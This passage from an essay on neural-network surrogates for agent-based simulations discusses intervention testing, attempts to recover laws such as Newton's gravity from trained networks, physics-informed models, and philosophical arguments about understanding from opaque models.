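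Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs minor. That is fair for the hybrid and the recurrent network, but the equations' error rose more than fourfold. The translation ω is the only adjustable part of that surrogate, and probably no single translation suits runs both with and without lockdowns.

In one example, a lockdown at step 7 reduced infections in the simulator. The hybrid with ordinary training predicted that infections would rise temporarily before returning roughly to their course without a lockdown. Its equations can't have produced the rise, because when α is zero the infected share changes at the rate −βI, which is never positive. The error must come from the recurrent network, whose training included no sudden drop in α.

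Mistakes like this could change a policymaker's decision. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The recurrent network with ordinary training ranked "no lockdown" as the best policy in one of five repeats, and never ranked it worst. After training with lockdowns, no surrogate ranked it best, and all ranked it worst in every repeat except the equations, which did so in three of five. Dyer and colleagues suggest testing surrogates by whether they rank policies in the same order as the simulator. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar check by running 1,000 emission paths through a surrogate and its simulator, and finds that the two rank the paths consistently.

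The benefit of training on interventions varies. Dyer and colleagues also simulated a grassland with sheep and wolves, where a policymaker adds bears that eat both. Including runs with added bears in the training data halved the recurrent network's squared error on intervention tests, but cut the hybrid's by only a fifth.

The surrogates ran only about three times as fast as the epidemic simulator. At that speed, it takes about 1,500 surrogate runs to recover the time spent on the 1,000 simulator runs that supplied the training data, not counting the time to train the surrogates. The speedup should be greater for larger populations, because the surrogates work with three counts however many agents there are.

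A surrogate can also have a low abstraction error and be badly wrong about one intervention. If its error is 0.01 on 99 interventions and 5 on the hundredth, the average is about 0.06. The share of interventions with an error of at least ε can't exceed the average error divided by ε, so in this example at most 6 percent can have an error of 1 or more. That limit is little help if a government is about to adopt the hundredth intervention. An earlier definition by Sander Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error across interventions instead of the average, which guards against this problem but makes training harder.

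### Adding knowledge instead of runs

Researchers can't always simulate the change they care about, and for data from the real world there may be no simulator to run. Yao and colleagues propose a repair that uses partial knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose that a trained network G predicts the next state from the current state x, an input s that someone wants to change, and other conditions z. They hold s at a fixed reference value s₀ inside the network and add its known direct effect Γ separately:

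prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Yao and colleagues then retrain the network briefly on the original data. Because the network now always receives the same value of s, it can no longer use s as a stand-in for the other inputs. In a test on a substance that drifts and spreads in a flow, where they could calculate the right answers exactly, this cut the error in the response by up to 89.6 percent. The method assumes that s acts directly only through the known effect, which they have to supply themselves.

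Wang and colleagues supply a different piece of knowledge, the form in which a parameter θ enters the equations of motion:

rate of change = θ · g(z) + h(z)

Here z is the state of the system, and the model learns the functions g and h from data. If it learns them correctly, it gives the right answer for any value of θ, even far outside the training range. In simulations of an electromagnetic cavity, a grid of charged particles and shallow water, small models of this form transferred to unseen parameter values, while models of the same size without it did no better than chance. When the researchers changed a parameter for which they had not supplied such a form, errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions.

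### When no good summary exists

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extended the approach of Dyer and colleagues to ask when a country behaves like a single agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. A tax or a campaign can lower *a*. The surrogate replaces each country's citizens with one decision-maker whose benefit has the same form.

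The surrogate's success depended on the voting system. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, which charges people for the cost their votes impose on others, a country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. The citizens' formulas add up to a formula of the same shape, with the sums of a, b and d as coefficients, so one decision-maker can represent the country exactly. The surrogate's error under this system was 95.0 percent lower than that of a baseline that ignored the interventions, compared with 88.6 percent lower under median voting.

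When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the surrogate did 9.3 percent worse than the baseline. This is probably due in part to the randomness of the choice, since nobody can predict which citizen will be picked. A surrogate that predicted probabilities might do better.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty scores meant to measure whether a summary-level model is valid. They used ten systems with known correct summaries. For a simulated gas of particles, the correct summary includes the ideal gas law, and for an agent-based model of predators and prey, it is a standard pair of population equations. They then made deliberately wrong versions of the summaries to test which scores could distinguish them from the correct ones.

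A surrogate's fit to observed outputs did not reliably show whether it would respond correctly when the system was changed. Comparing Sobol indices also did badly, often scoring correct surrogates poorly. Scores based on causal abstraction worked, but only when researchers also scrambled the parts of the detailed system that the surrogate leaves out and checked whether the result changed. Without this check, a surrogate can pass while omitting a real cause.

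About 30 random interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong models. Rare errors take more tests to find. If a model is wrong about one intervention in a hundred, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

### One step at a time, and in a loop

Many surrogates predict only the next step. To simulate a whole history, a researcher uses each prediction as the next input, so early errors affect all later predictions. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and the system multiplies existing errors by 1.1 at every step, the total error after 50 steps is about 11.6. If the system instead multiplies them by 0.9, the same error per step never adds up to 0.1.

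Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested surrogates separately on single steps and whole runs. They placed 17 agents on a circle, each controlled by a language model. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. Sometimes the agents ended up bunched together. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the language model, so they fitted surrogates that predicted the probability of each action from the others' positions.

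They fitted three surrogates, one for each way of describing the positions to the agents. One description was a summary of six numbers. The other two were tables that divided the circle into 24 sectors, one labelled by the sectors' centres and the other by their edges. All three surrogates predicted responses to held-out arrangements well enough to meet the researchers' criteria.

Before running any surrogate in a loop, Ezaki and colleagues checked whether the training data covered the arrangements that interacting agents create. None of the 36 arrangements they examined for the table labelled by centres had adequate support, and 5.3 percent of the 1,430 for the table labelled by edges did. All 1,430 had a match in the training data, but the language model had often responded inconsistently to matching arrangements. The researchers then stopped work on both surrogates.

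The surrogate for the six-number summary had a narrower fault. It gave staying put a probability of roughly 4 to 24 percent in arrangements where the language model always moved. Its predictions of staying were right when the other agents formed two balanced groups on opposite sides, so the researchers gave balanced arrangements a separate predictor. They then froze the surrogate and compared it with 44 new runs of the language-model agents, with new settings for how far an action moves an agent. On average, the repair reduced the error in the probability of staying by 0.061, but it reduced the error in the final degree of bunching by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The repaired version was not better on every measure.

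Ezaki and colleagues could change how far an action moves an agent without retraining anything, because their surrogate replaced only the agents and they kept the program that moves them. The changes a researcher can make without retraining depend on which part of the simulator the surrogate replaces. *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks* (2025) does something similar for Schelling's model. Its surrogate learns how individual agents change from one step to the next, and it reproduces both those changes and the collective pattern beyond the period covered in training. A surrogate of this kind tracks every agent, so a researcher should be able to rearrange the agents and run it again, but a new movement rule would require new training runs.

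### What passing a test proves

A surrogate that passes an intervention test matches the simulator on the interventions and summaries tested, but it may work differently. In the lockdown experiment, the recurrent network and the hybrid had almost the same error, 3.48 and 3.35, though only the hybrid contains any epidemiology. Neither model represents neighbours, through whom the disease spreads in the simulator. As with clustering, different mechanisms can pass the same test, though more varied interventions would rule out more of them.

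Méloux and colleagues warn that a bad model could pass if someone contrived a complicated enough translation between the detailed system and the summary. They also note that a valid abstraction may still be a poor explanation because it is needlessly complicated or has the wrong level of detail.

Agreement with a simulator does not show that the simulator is right. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulated online communities, argues that causal estimates from a simulation hold only for the simulated world unless the simulation's outcome rates approximate the real ones. In the lattice epidemic, for example, a lockdown stops every infection, which no real lockdown does.

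Still, one could argue that for a question about summaries, an accurate response to interventions is all the understanding needed. Explanatory understanding is supposed to show what would happen if the causes were different, and a surrogate with a low abstraction error predicts this. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Similarly, a health minister who wants to know how many infections a lockdown at step 7 would prevent doesn't need to know which people are near each other.

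This is persuasive as long as the minister's questions stay within the tested set. Suppose the minister next asks whether to seal off one district. The surrogate's three counts include no information about districts, so it can't predict the effect, and the researchers would need a new summary and new runs. Knowing the mechanism helps with questions that nobody thought of during training. Someone who knows that the disease passes only between adjacent cells can see at once that a compact outbreak spreads only at its edge, and that sealing the edge would contain it.

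The minister may also want a reason for the answer. A reader can see from the equations why a lockdown works, because αIS is the only term that adds infected people and a lockdown makes it zero. Even after training with lockdowns, though, the equations had more than twice the hybrid's error on the intervention tests. The recurrent network predicts the fall in infections much more accurately, but a reader can't find a comparable term among its thousands of weights.

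## Can the mechanism be read out of a trained surrogate?

The recurrent network's weights might still hold a term for new infections in scrambled form. Researchers have tried to recover such hidden structure by searching for a formula that matches a network's behaviour, and by designing the network so that one part of it must represent the quantity they want. These methods are easiest to judge when the network learned from a simulator whose law is known, because the researchers can check the answer. Many tests therefore use planets and Newton's law of gravity, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them, where G is a constant.

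### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the orbit experiment mentioned earlier, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets whose masses and orbits were drawn at random. They left out the planets' tiny pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next symbols, much as a language model predicts the next word.

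On solar systems outside the training data, the predictions' squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive-bias probe to test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They fine-tuned it on new tasks, briefly continuing its training on a small new dataset, and observed how it generalised. Many functions fit a few examples, so the way the network extends the examples to other cases shows its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn.

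In a simpler system from the same study, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves right, moves left or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences and had it label others. They did this for 100 random labellings. If the network's answers depend on where the counter is, sequences that end on the same square should get the same label, and sequences that end on different squares should often get different ones. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart, although before fine-tuning the move it ranked as most likely had always been legal.

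For the orbits, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies take the place of the squares. In Newton's mechanics, these quantities determine how the bodies will move. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

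They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For our solar system, they trained it on 1 percent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and looked for a formula that fit its predictions.

### Symbolic regression, step by step

Ordinary regression starts from a formula of fixed shape and finds the best numbers to put in it. Symbolic regression searches over the shapes as well. PySR, the program that Vafa and colleagues used, does this by a kind of artificial evolution:

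1. The researcher chooses the ingredients. Here they were the variables m₁, m₂ and r, and the operations of addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponential and inverse (1/x).
2. The researcher collects the data to fit, in this case 1,000 of the network's force predictions together with the true masses and distances.
3. The program generates many random short formulas and measures how badly each one fits.
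4. It keeps the better ones and alters them at random, for example by swapping one operation for another or grafting part of one formula onto another, then adjusts their constants. It repeats this many times.
5. It records the best formula of each length, counting every variable, constant and operation, and favours one beyond which extra length improves the fit very little.

Suppose both masses are 1 and the predicted forces at distances 1, 2 and 4 are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. On average, the best single constant is off by about 0.31 and 1/r by about 0.15. The formula 1/(r·r) fits exactly, so a longer formula cannot fit better. Newton's full law, apart from its constant, has a length of 8. Vafa and colleagues allowed lengths up to 20, so their search could have found it.

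The search never found Newton's law. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the formulas did not contain the distance. The researchers then replaced the network with a very simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of this predictor's output. This is a good control because it shows that the search could succeed and that the fault was in the network's predictions.

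Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A more modest reading is that its predictions followed no short formula, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, anyone who took one of these formulas for the mechanism would have been badly misled, even though the network predicted orbits almost perfectly.

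### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins is initially represented by an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours. They examined the trained network of Vafa and colleagues with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates explained only 86 percent of their variation, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. Calculating a force requires accurate distances, which cannot be obtained from such inaccurate positions.

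Liu and colleagues therefore trained new, smaller networks on simulated orbits and gave them the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the new networks then predicted better than networks that used bins.

Yet the network did not consistently represent the force better than the orbit's ellipse. With a history of 100 positions, a linear probe explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the ellipse's length and width, but only about 90 percent for the force. When Liu and colleagues cut the history to two positions, the probe explained 99.9 percent for the force and about 90 percent for the ellipse.

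Newton's mechanics makes the difference easy to understand. Over a short time step Δt, it gives approximately

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

The first two terms move the planet in a straight line at its present speed, and a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. For a circular orbit of radius 1, in Liu and colleagues' units and with time steps of 0.2, the straight line misses the planet's next position by about 0.04. Every orbit in the data is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, as Kepler found. A network that receives only two positions can correct the error only by working out the pull, but one that receives 100 positions can instead fit the ellipse and continue around it. Fitting the ellipse also averages out noise in the individual positions, and Liu and colleagues found that longer histories gave smaller errors. Training for accurate prediction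 alone therefore favours fitting the ellipse over working out the pull.

Kepler's ellipses correctly describe these orbits but don't explain why planets follow them. If a rocket pushed the planet partway through its orbit, the planet would leave the old ellipse, but someone who knew the force could calculate its new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would work in cases far outside its training.

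They conclude that a few simple, general assumptions are enough to produce the right model of the world. But their experiment was easier than the original because they gave the sun the same strength of pull in every system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, which the network received directly. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass ranged from half that of the sun to five times as much. The same two positions could occur around a light star or a heavy one, so the network would need at least a third to determine the next.

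The evidence also differs in kind. Vafa and colleagues warn that many quantities may be recoverable from a network's internal values, and that a linear probe can't show which ones the network uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only what the researcher already knows to look for, and that their network doesn't supply an equation.

### "Explanation in, explanation out"

Lemos and colleagues (2023) had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from a neural network trained on orbits. They used a graph network, in which each body is a node and a link joins each pair of interacting bodies. According to Vafa and colleagues, the method worked because it built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. These laws relate a body's acceleration to its mass and the force on it, and make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The network then only has to learn how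 the force depends on the two bodies, and the researcher knows which part of the network to search for a formula.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, cites this as a case in which scientists can show that parts of a network calculate variables that figure in a law. But they can show it only because they already have the explanation, which he describes as "a bit 'explanation in, explanation out'". He adds that finding such a variable in a network isn't enough, since the network must also use it to make its predictions.

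This objection matters less the further the result goes beyond what was assumed. Lemos and colleagues got the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the data, since Newton's laws of motion don't imply it. Those laws apply just as well to a weight on a spring, where the force grows with distance.

In a smaller example, the researcher supplied nearly all of the explanation before training. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained networks on a small set of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One network fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured real regularities, such as the times when Mars seems to move backwards, but the curves gave no information about the shape of the orbit. Into the other, Freeborn built an elliptical orbit around the sun and Kepler's rule for how fast a planet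 moves along it, leaving the details to be fitted in training. This gave an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093) and a period of 687.05 days, which is almost exactly right. These are good measurements, but the explanation of the backward motion came from Kepler. Freeborn concedes that the assumptions encode some of Kepler's insight in advance.

People who build surrogates have the simulator's code, so they already know some facts they can use as assumptions, such as whether each step depends only on the present state. For the same reason, they gain little from recovering the code's rules from a trained network. A law for the collective pattern in an agent-based model would be more useful, because the code doesn't contain one.

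### Learning an equation from simulated agents

In the lockdown study, Dyer and colleagues took their equations for the whole population from a textbook. In equation learning, researchers try to find such equations from the simulation runs instead. They record a summary of the simulation at every step, calculate how much it changes from each step to the next, and list candidate terms. An algorithm then searches for a weighted sum of as few of these terms as possible that predicts the change.

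A constructed epidemic makes a good worked example. In each step, every healthy person in a large population meets one other person at random and, if that person is infected, catches the disease with probability 0.5. Every infected person recovers with probability 0.1 and can then catch it again. Averaged over many runs, the infected share I changes like this:

| Infected share I | Change in one step | Change divided by I |
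|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the candidate terms are I, I² and I³. The last column falls in a straight line, 0.4 − 0.5·I, so the change is 0.4·I − 0.5·I², and the algorithm drops I³. Someone who knows that this is an epidemic can rewrite the result as 0.5·I·(1 − I) − 0.1·I. The first term is the infections and the second is the recoveries, and the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 are the probabilities in the agents' rules.

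That last step relied on knowing the subject. The same equation also describes the occupied share of a tissue with no infection, in which, at each step, each cell tries with probability 0.5 to place a daughter cell at a random site, succeeds only if the site is empty, and dies with probability 0.1. Equifinality therefore applies to equations as well as to clusters of outcomes.

The list of candidate terms matters as much. On the grid that Dyer and colleagues used, the disease passes only between adjacent cells. A square block of n infected cells has 4√n healthy neighbours, so at an infection probability of 0.3, blocks of 25, 100 and 400 cells infect 6, 12 and 24 others on average in the next step. If the researcher's list contains only n and n², a formula fitted to the two smaller blocks predicts −144 new infections for the largest. If the list also includes √n, the fit can find 1.2√n, which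 matches all three blocks. The edge of a square grows as the square root of its area, so a reader might guess from this formula that the disease spreads only at the edge.

However, the researcher has to think of including √n or use a symbolic regression that can build it. The formula also stops working as the block becomes ragged, and it does not work for scattered infections. As the last section showed, no equation in n alone can cover both blocks and scattered infections.

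### Physics-informed networks

A researcher who already has the equation can use it in training. The usual method changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = misfit to the data + λ₁ · (violation of the equation) + λ₂ · (violation of the starting and boundary conditions)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of error counts. Another method changes the network's architecture to suit the physics. Researchers call both kinds of network physics-informed and hope they will be easier to interpret as well as more accurate. Meskhidze, in *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, examined two uses in astronomy and found the hoped-for interpretability in only one.

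Moschou and colleagues (2023) studied the region at the edge of a solar system where the stream of particles from the star abruptly slows to below the speed of sound. A good simulator exists but is slow, so they trained a network on its output, adding terms to the loss for the governing equation and the boundary conditions. The network needed only a fraction of the data that an ordinary one would. They wrote that such a network could discover the underlying physics from data. Meskhidze points out that in practice it estimated one number in an equation they had supplied, an index of how the gas exchanges energy with its surroundings. The extra terms also didn't make it clearer how the network reached its answers, since its developers could not yet tell how training balanced one term against another. Meskhidze doesn't consider this a problem, because anyone who wants an explanation can go back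 to the simulator.

The more successful use was by Martin and Schaub, who needed to model gravity close to an asteroid, where a spacecraft might land but the standard formulas break down because the body is irregular. Over three papers, they first added to the loss the rule that acceleration is the downhill slope of the gravitational potential. They then changed the architecture, rescaled the output so that training no longer underweighted the weak field at high altitude, and combined the network with a rough gravity formula. Meskhidze argues that this repeated adjustment gave them better grounds for thinking that the network relies on the physical link between position and gravity. Such grounds matter more here because no dependable simulator is available.

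Her distinction is sensible, but in the asteroid case the gain is mostly in confidence. Martin and Schaub learned what their network responds to and how to correct it. They didn't extract a mechanism from it, and the mechanism of gravity was already known.

### Quantities that nobody supplied

Some networks have learned scientific quantities without help from their designers. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe an experiment by Iten and colleagues (2020) with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its data into a middle layer of only a few units. Iten and colleagues trained a version of it to predict a simulated pendulum's later positions from earlier ones. The middle layer came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation, for the restoring force and damping, though the equation was not in the data.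 Another network learned to predict where the sun and planets appear from Earth, and its middle layer came to represent angles measured around the sun.

Particle physics has a similar example. Physicists looking for a new particle often calculate its mass from the energies and momenta of the fragments it leaves in the detector. Baldi and colleagues (2014) found that adding calculated quantities of this kind did not improve a network trained only on the fragments. Chang and colleagues (2018) then reweighted their data so that every mass was equally common, which prevented the network from learning to identify the particle by its mass. A network that had been very good at identifying the particle now failed badly, so it had evidently been relying on mass even though mass was not one of its inputs.

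This is stronger evidence than a linear probe can give, because Chang and colleagues removed a quantity and observed the effect. But they had to know which quantity to remove. The reweighting changed the distributions of other measurements only slightly, and Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone without the concept of mass would have noticed what was missing.

They also raise the possibility that a network depends on properties for which people have no concept. Image classifiers, for example, can succeed by using patterns that people don't notice and that a little noise destroys. If a surrogate worked this way, scientists might not understand even a perfect read-out of it.

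### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is a general account of why networks are so hard to interpret. He uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which a system understands a property if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually fractured into many locally reliable pieces. These pieces are described in variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject, and few principles connect them.

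Freeborn's clearest example of a network that overcame this learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. He trained it on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the training pairs. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. Its scores for possible answers were then a combination of a few regular waves, as expected if they depended only on the sum of the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already identified the method in detail in a similar network, which turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. The training included a penalty on large weights, without which such a network stays at the memorising stage.

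Freeborn cites a different result for arithmetic in large language models. Nikankin and colleagues found that the models use a collection of rules of thumb that each work for some sums, rather than a memorised table or the general rule.

The board game Othello is harder to classify, because two groups seem to disagree about it. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and never showed it the board. They could recover the state of about 98 percent of the squares from its internal values, and when they altered those values to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive-bias probe to transformers trained on the same game. Although the predicted moves were almost always legal, training on the game made the transformers no better at treating identical boards alike on a new task, and worse at telling different boards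 apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

Both results can be right, because a network could use its record of the board to predict moves but not for anything else. We would expect this if Freeborn's hypothesis is correct. But the hypothesis is only about what networks usually do, so no single example could refute it, and training can sometimes combine the pieces, as it did in the addition network.

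### Where read-out has worked

Researchers have recovered all or part of a mechanism from a trained network when several conditions held at once. One was that the training data recorded the system step by step, as lists of planetary positions do. A surrogate that predicts the final degree of segregation directly from the settings of Schelling's model is trained without data on individual moves, so no analysis of its weights could recover how one move leads to another.

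Reading out the mechanism also requires a short law in terms of quantities that the network receives or can work out. Newton's law and the addition rule are examples. An epidemic on a grid, described only by the number of infected cells, has no such law, but a formula search would still return a formula.

The designers usually constrained the network so that using the mechanism was the easiest way to predict well. Lemos and colleagues did this with laws of motion, Iten and colleagues with a narrow layer, and Liu and colleagues with a history of two positions. Such constraints can reduce accuracy, as they did for Liu and colleagues, so a team that chooses its surrogate only by held-out error may discard the one that is easiest to interpret.

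Finally, in every one of these successes the researchers already knew the answer, so they could recognise it. None of these methods has yet revealed a mechanism that was new to science. Recognising a known quantity in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it, so the most convincing studies changed or removed the quantity as well, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board and Chang and colleagues did with mass.

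Schelling's model would suit a test that meets all these conditions. The graph-based surrogate from the last section already learns how individual agents change from one step to the next. A researcher could use it to compute the probability that an agent moves, given the agent's neighbours, and run symbolic regression on the results. If the surrogate has learned the rule, this probability should jump when the share of like neighbours falls below the demanded level, and it should not depend on the total number of agents on the board.

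## Can scientists gain understanding from a model they cannot read?

So far, researchers have read mechanisms out of trained networks only when they already knew what to look for. On a new problem, scientists will usually have to learn from a neural-network surrogate without being able to read it. Philosophers disagree about whether this can give understanding, and of what kind. Their arguments mainly concern networks trained on observations, such as medical records or weather measurements, whereas a surrogate is trained on a simulator's runs. This difference weakens some of the arguments and strengthens others, but philosophers seldom discuss it.

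### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists generally do not need to understand a model before they can use it to understand something else. In her view, link uncertainty limits understanding much more than opacity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon that scientists want to explain with it.

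One of her examples is a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 7, written 7!, is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program treats 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and continues down to 1 before it does any multiplying. Another keeps a running product, which goes 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. A climate scientist whose model needs a factorial doesn't have to know which program computes it. The difference would matter for other purposes, such as stopping the program halfway to see how far it had got, which only the running product allows.

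Sullivan treats Schelling's model in the same way. We learn the same thing about segregation whether the model runs on a computer or a checkerboard, and whether or not we follow the path of any particular coin. But she accepts that if people knew only that the model turns scattered boards into clustered ones, and not the rule about neighbours, their understanding would be "quite limited". The same is true of someone who has a machine for computing factorials but doesn't know what a factorial is. Someone who does know can understand factorials just as well without seeing how the machine works.

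She thinks trained networks fall short of this extreme, because their builders know how the training works and can test which inputs matter. To show that the link is what counts, she compares three networks she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so they can use the network to help explain why a patient needs a biopsy.

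Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the disease itself. The last network used dating-site photographs to guess whether people were gay. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming habits and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that how much these networks explain depends on how good the evidence is for the link between the network and the phenomenon it models.

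The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. Testing that would require comparing models that differ in opacity but have equally good links.

### A surrogate has two links

Sullivan does not discuss surrogates in that paper, but her factorial example fits them well. Schelling's rules define the function that a surrogate of his model approximates, just as the definition of a factorial fixes what the sealed machine computes. Someone who has the surrogate and the rules is like the person who knows what a factorial is, while someone with only the surrogate knows little more than which settings go with which outcomes.

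The example also suggests that understanding comes from seeing why an answer is right. Seven books can stand on a shelf in 5,040 orders because there are seven choices for the first place, six for the second, and so on. A sealed machine will give the number, but a person can see the reason without it. By the same reasoning, a surrogate does no harm to someone who understands the simulator's rules, but having one doesn't by itself help them see why the rules have the effects they do.

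Link uncertainty also has two parts for a surrogate: the link between the surrogate and the simulator, and the link between the simulator and the world. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests reducing link uncertainty with further statistical models, clinical trials or long-term studies of patients. A researcher with a surrogate can measure its link to the simulator much more directly, by running the simulator at the same setting and comparing the results.

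Such a measurement covers only the conditions that somebody has compared. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) cites a network that Rasp and colleagues trained on a detailed physical model, for use inside a climate model. The network could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin, which was beyond its training data. Medical researchers often have to wait for new patients to discover a failure like this, but people who build surrogates can look for it in advance if they have the resources for the runs and think of the right conditions.

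None of this helps connect a model to the world. According to Sullivan, Schelling's model could not explain actual segregation when he published it, because nobody yet had evidence connecting personal preferences to real moves. That evidence came years later, from surveys of residents. More runs of the model, or of a surrogate, would not have supplied it.

### Knowing what process a model carries out

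Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think Sullivan's comparison between Schelling's model and trained networks fails. As Buijsman and Durán report the objection, Schelling's model can explain segregation only because we know what process it carries out, and we know this because Schelling wrote the rule for how agents move. Nobody writes such a rule into a network, and it is very hard to work one out from the weights.

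Räz and Beisbart also object to Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how an outcome could arise. Sullivan says it explains how a single model can predict many diseases. They reply that this concerns predictive modelling, whereas a how-possibly explanation of disease would describe a way people could fall ill. They allow that networks can give some *objectual* understanding, a grasp of how the things in some domain are connected. The connections may be merely statistical, so this is less than knowing why something happens.

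Their objection about the unknown process is much weaker when the researcher has a simulator, because the programmer wrote its rules just as Schelling wrote his. It still applies to the surrogate taken by itself. The objection about possibility applies in full. If a network predicts segregation from five settings, this shows that those settings can predict it, but the account of how segregation could arise is in the simulator.

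Predictability can itself be informative, though. If a surrogate accurately predicts single runs of Schelling's model, the random starting layout and the order of moves can't matter much to the final share of like neighbours. That would be worth knowing and hard to tell from the rules, and knowing it seems a fair example of objectual understanding.

### How it learns and what it learned

Florian Boge, another philosopher, explains why a network that nobody can read is more opaque than a simulation that nobody can follow. He distinguishes opacity about *how* a network learns and computes from opacity about *what* it has learned from its data. Researchers can investigate the two separately. For example, the particle physicists in the last section learned what a network relied on by removing the information about mass from its data, without studying how its weights changed during training.

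Simulations are opaque in the first way, since no one can follow billions of steps. Boge thinks they have no equivalent of the second. Their programmers start from a description of the system, so the variables in the code stand for things in it, whereas people who build networks start from a description of the data. A network's inputs and outputs have meanings, but its weights are only numbers that training adjusts. He worries mainly that a network relying on a feature for which physicists have no concept could leave them with a discovery they cannot explain.

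On this view, replacing a simulator with a neural network adds a new kind of opacity. But it should do less harm than in particle physics, where the process behind the data may be unknown. Beisbart summarises Boge's conditions for a network to improve understanding: scientists understand its inputs and outputs, know what it represents, and have connected this to the underlying mechanism. A researcher with a surrogate can usually meet all three conditions with respect to the simulator, because the inputs are named parameters, the network represents the simulator's input-output map, and the mechanism is in the code.

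Beisbart argues that these conditions are not enough, because the network must also use the explanation, and a surrogate that predicts final segregation directly from the settings does not calculate any moves.

Boge's worry still applies in one case. Thousands of simulated agents may follow some collective regularity that appears nowhere in their rules, and a surrogate might predict well by exploiting it even though nobody has noticed it. Unlike the particle physicist, however, the user can rerun the simulator and record any quantity that seems likely to be involved.

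### Beisbart's five conditions

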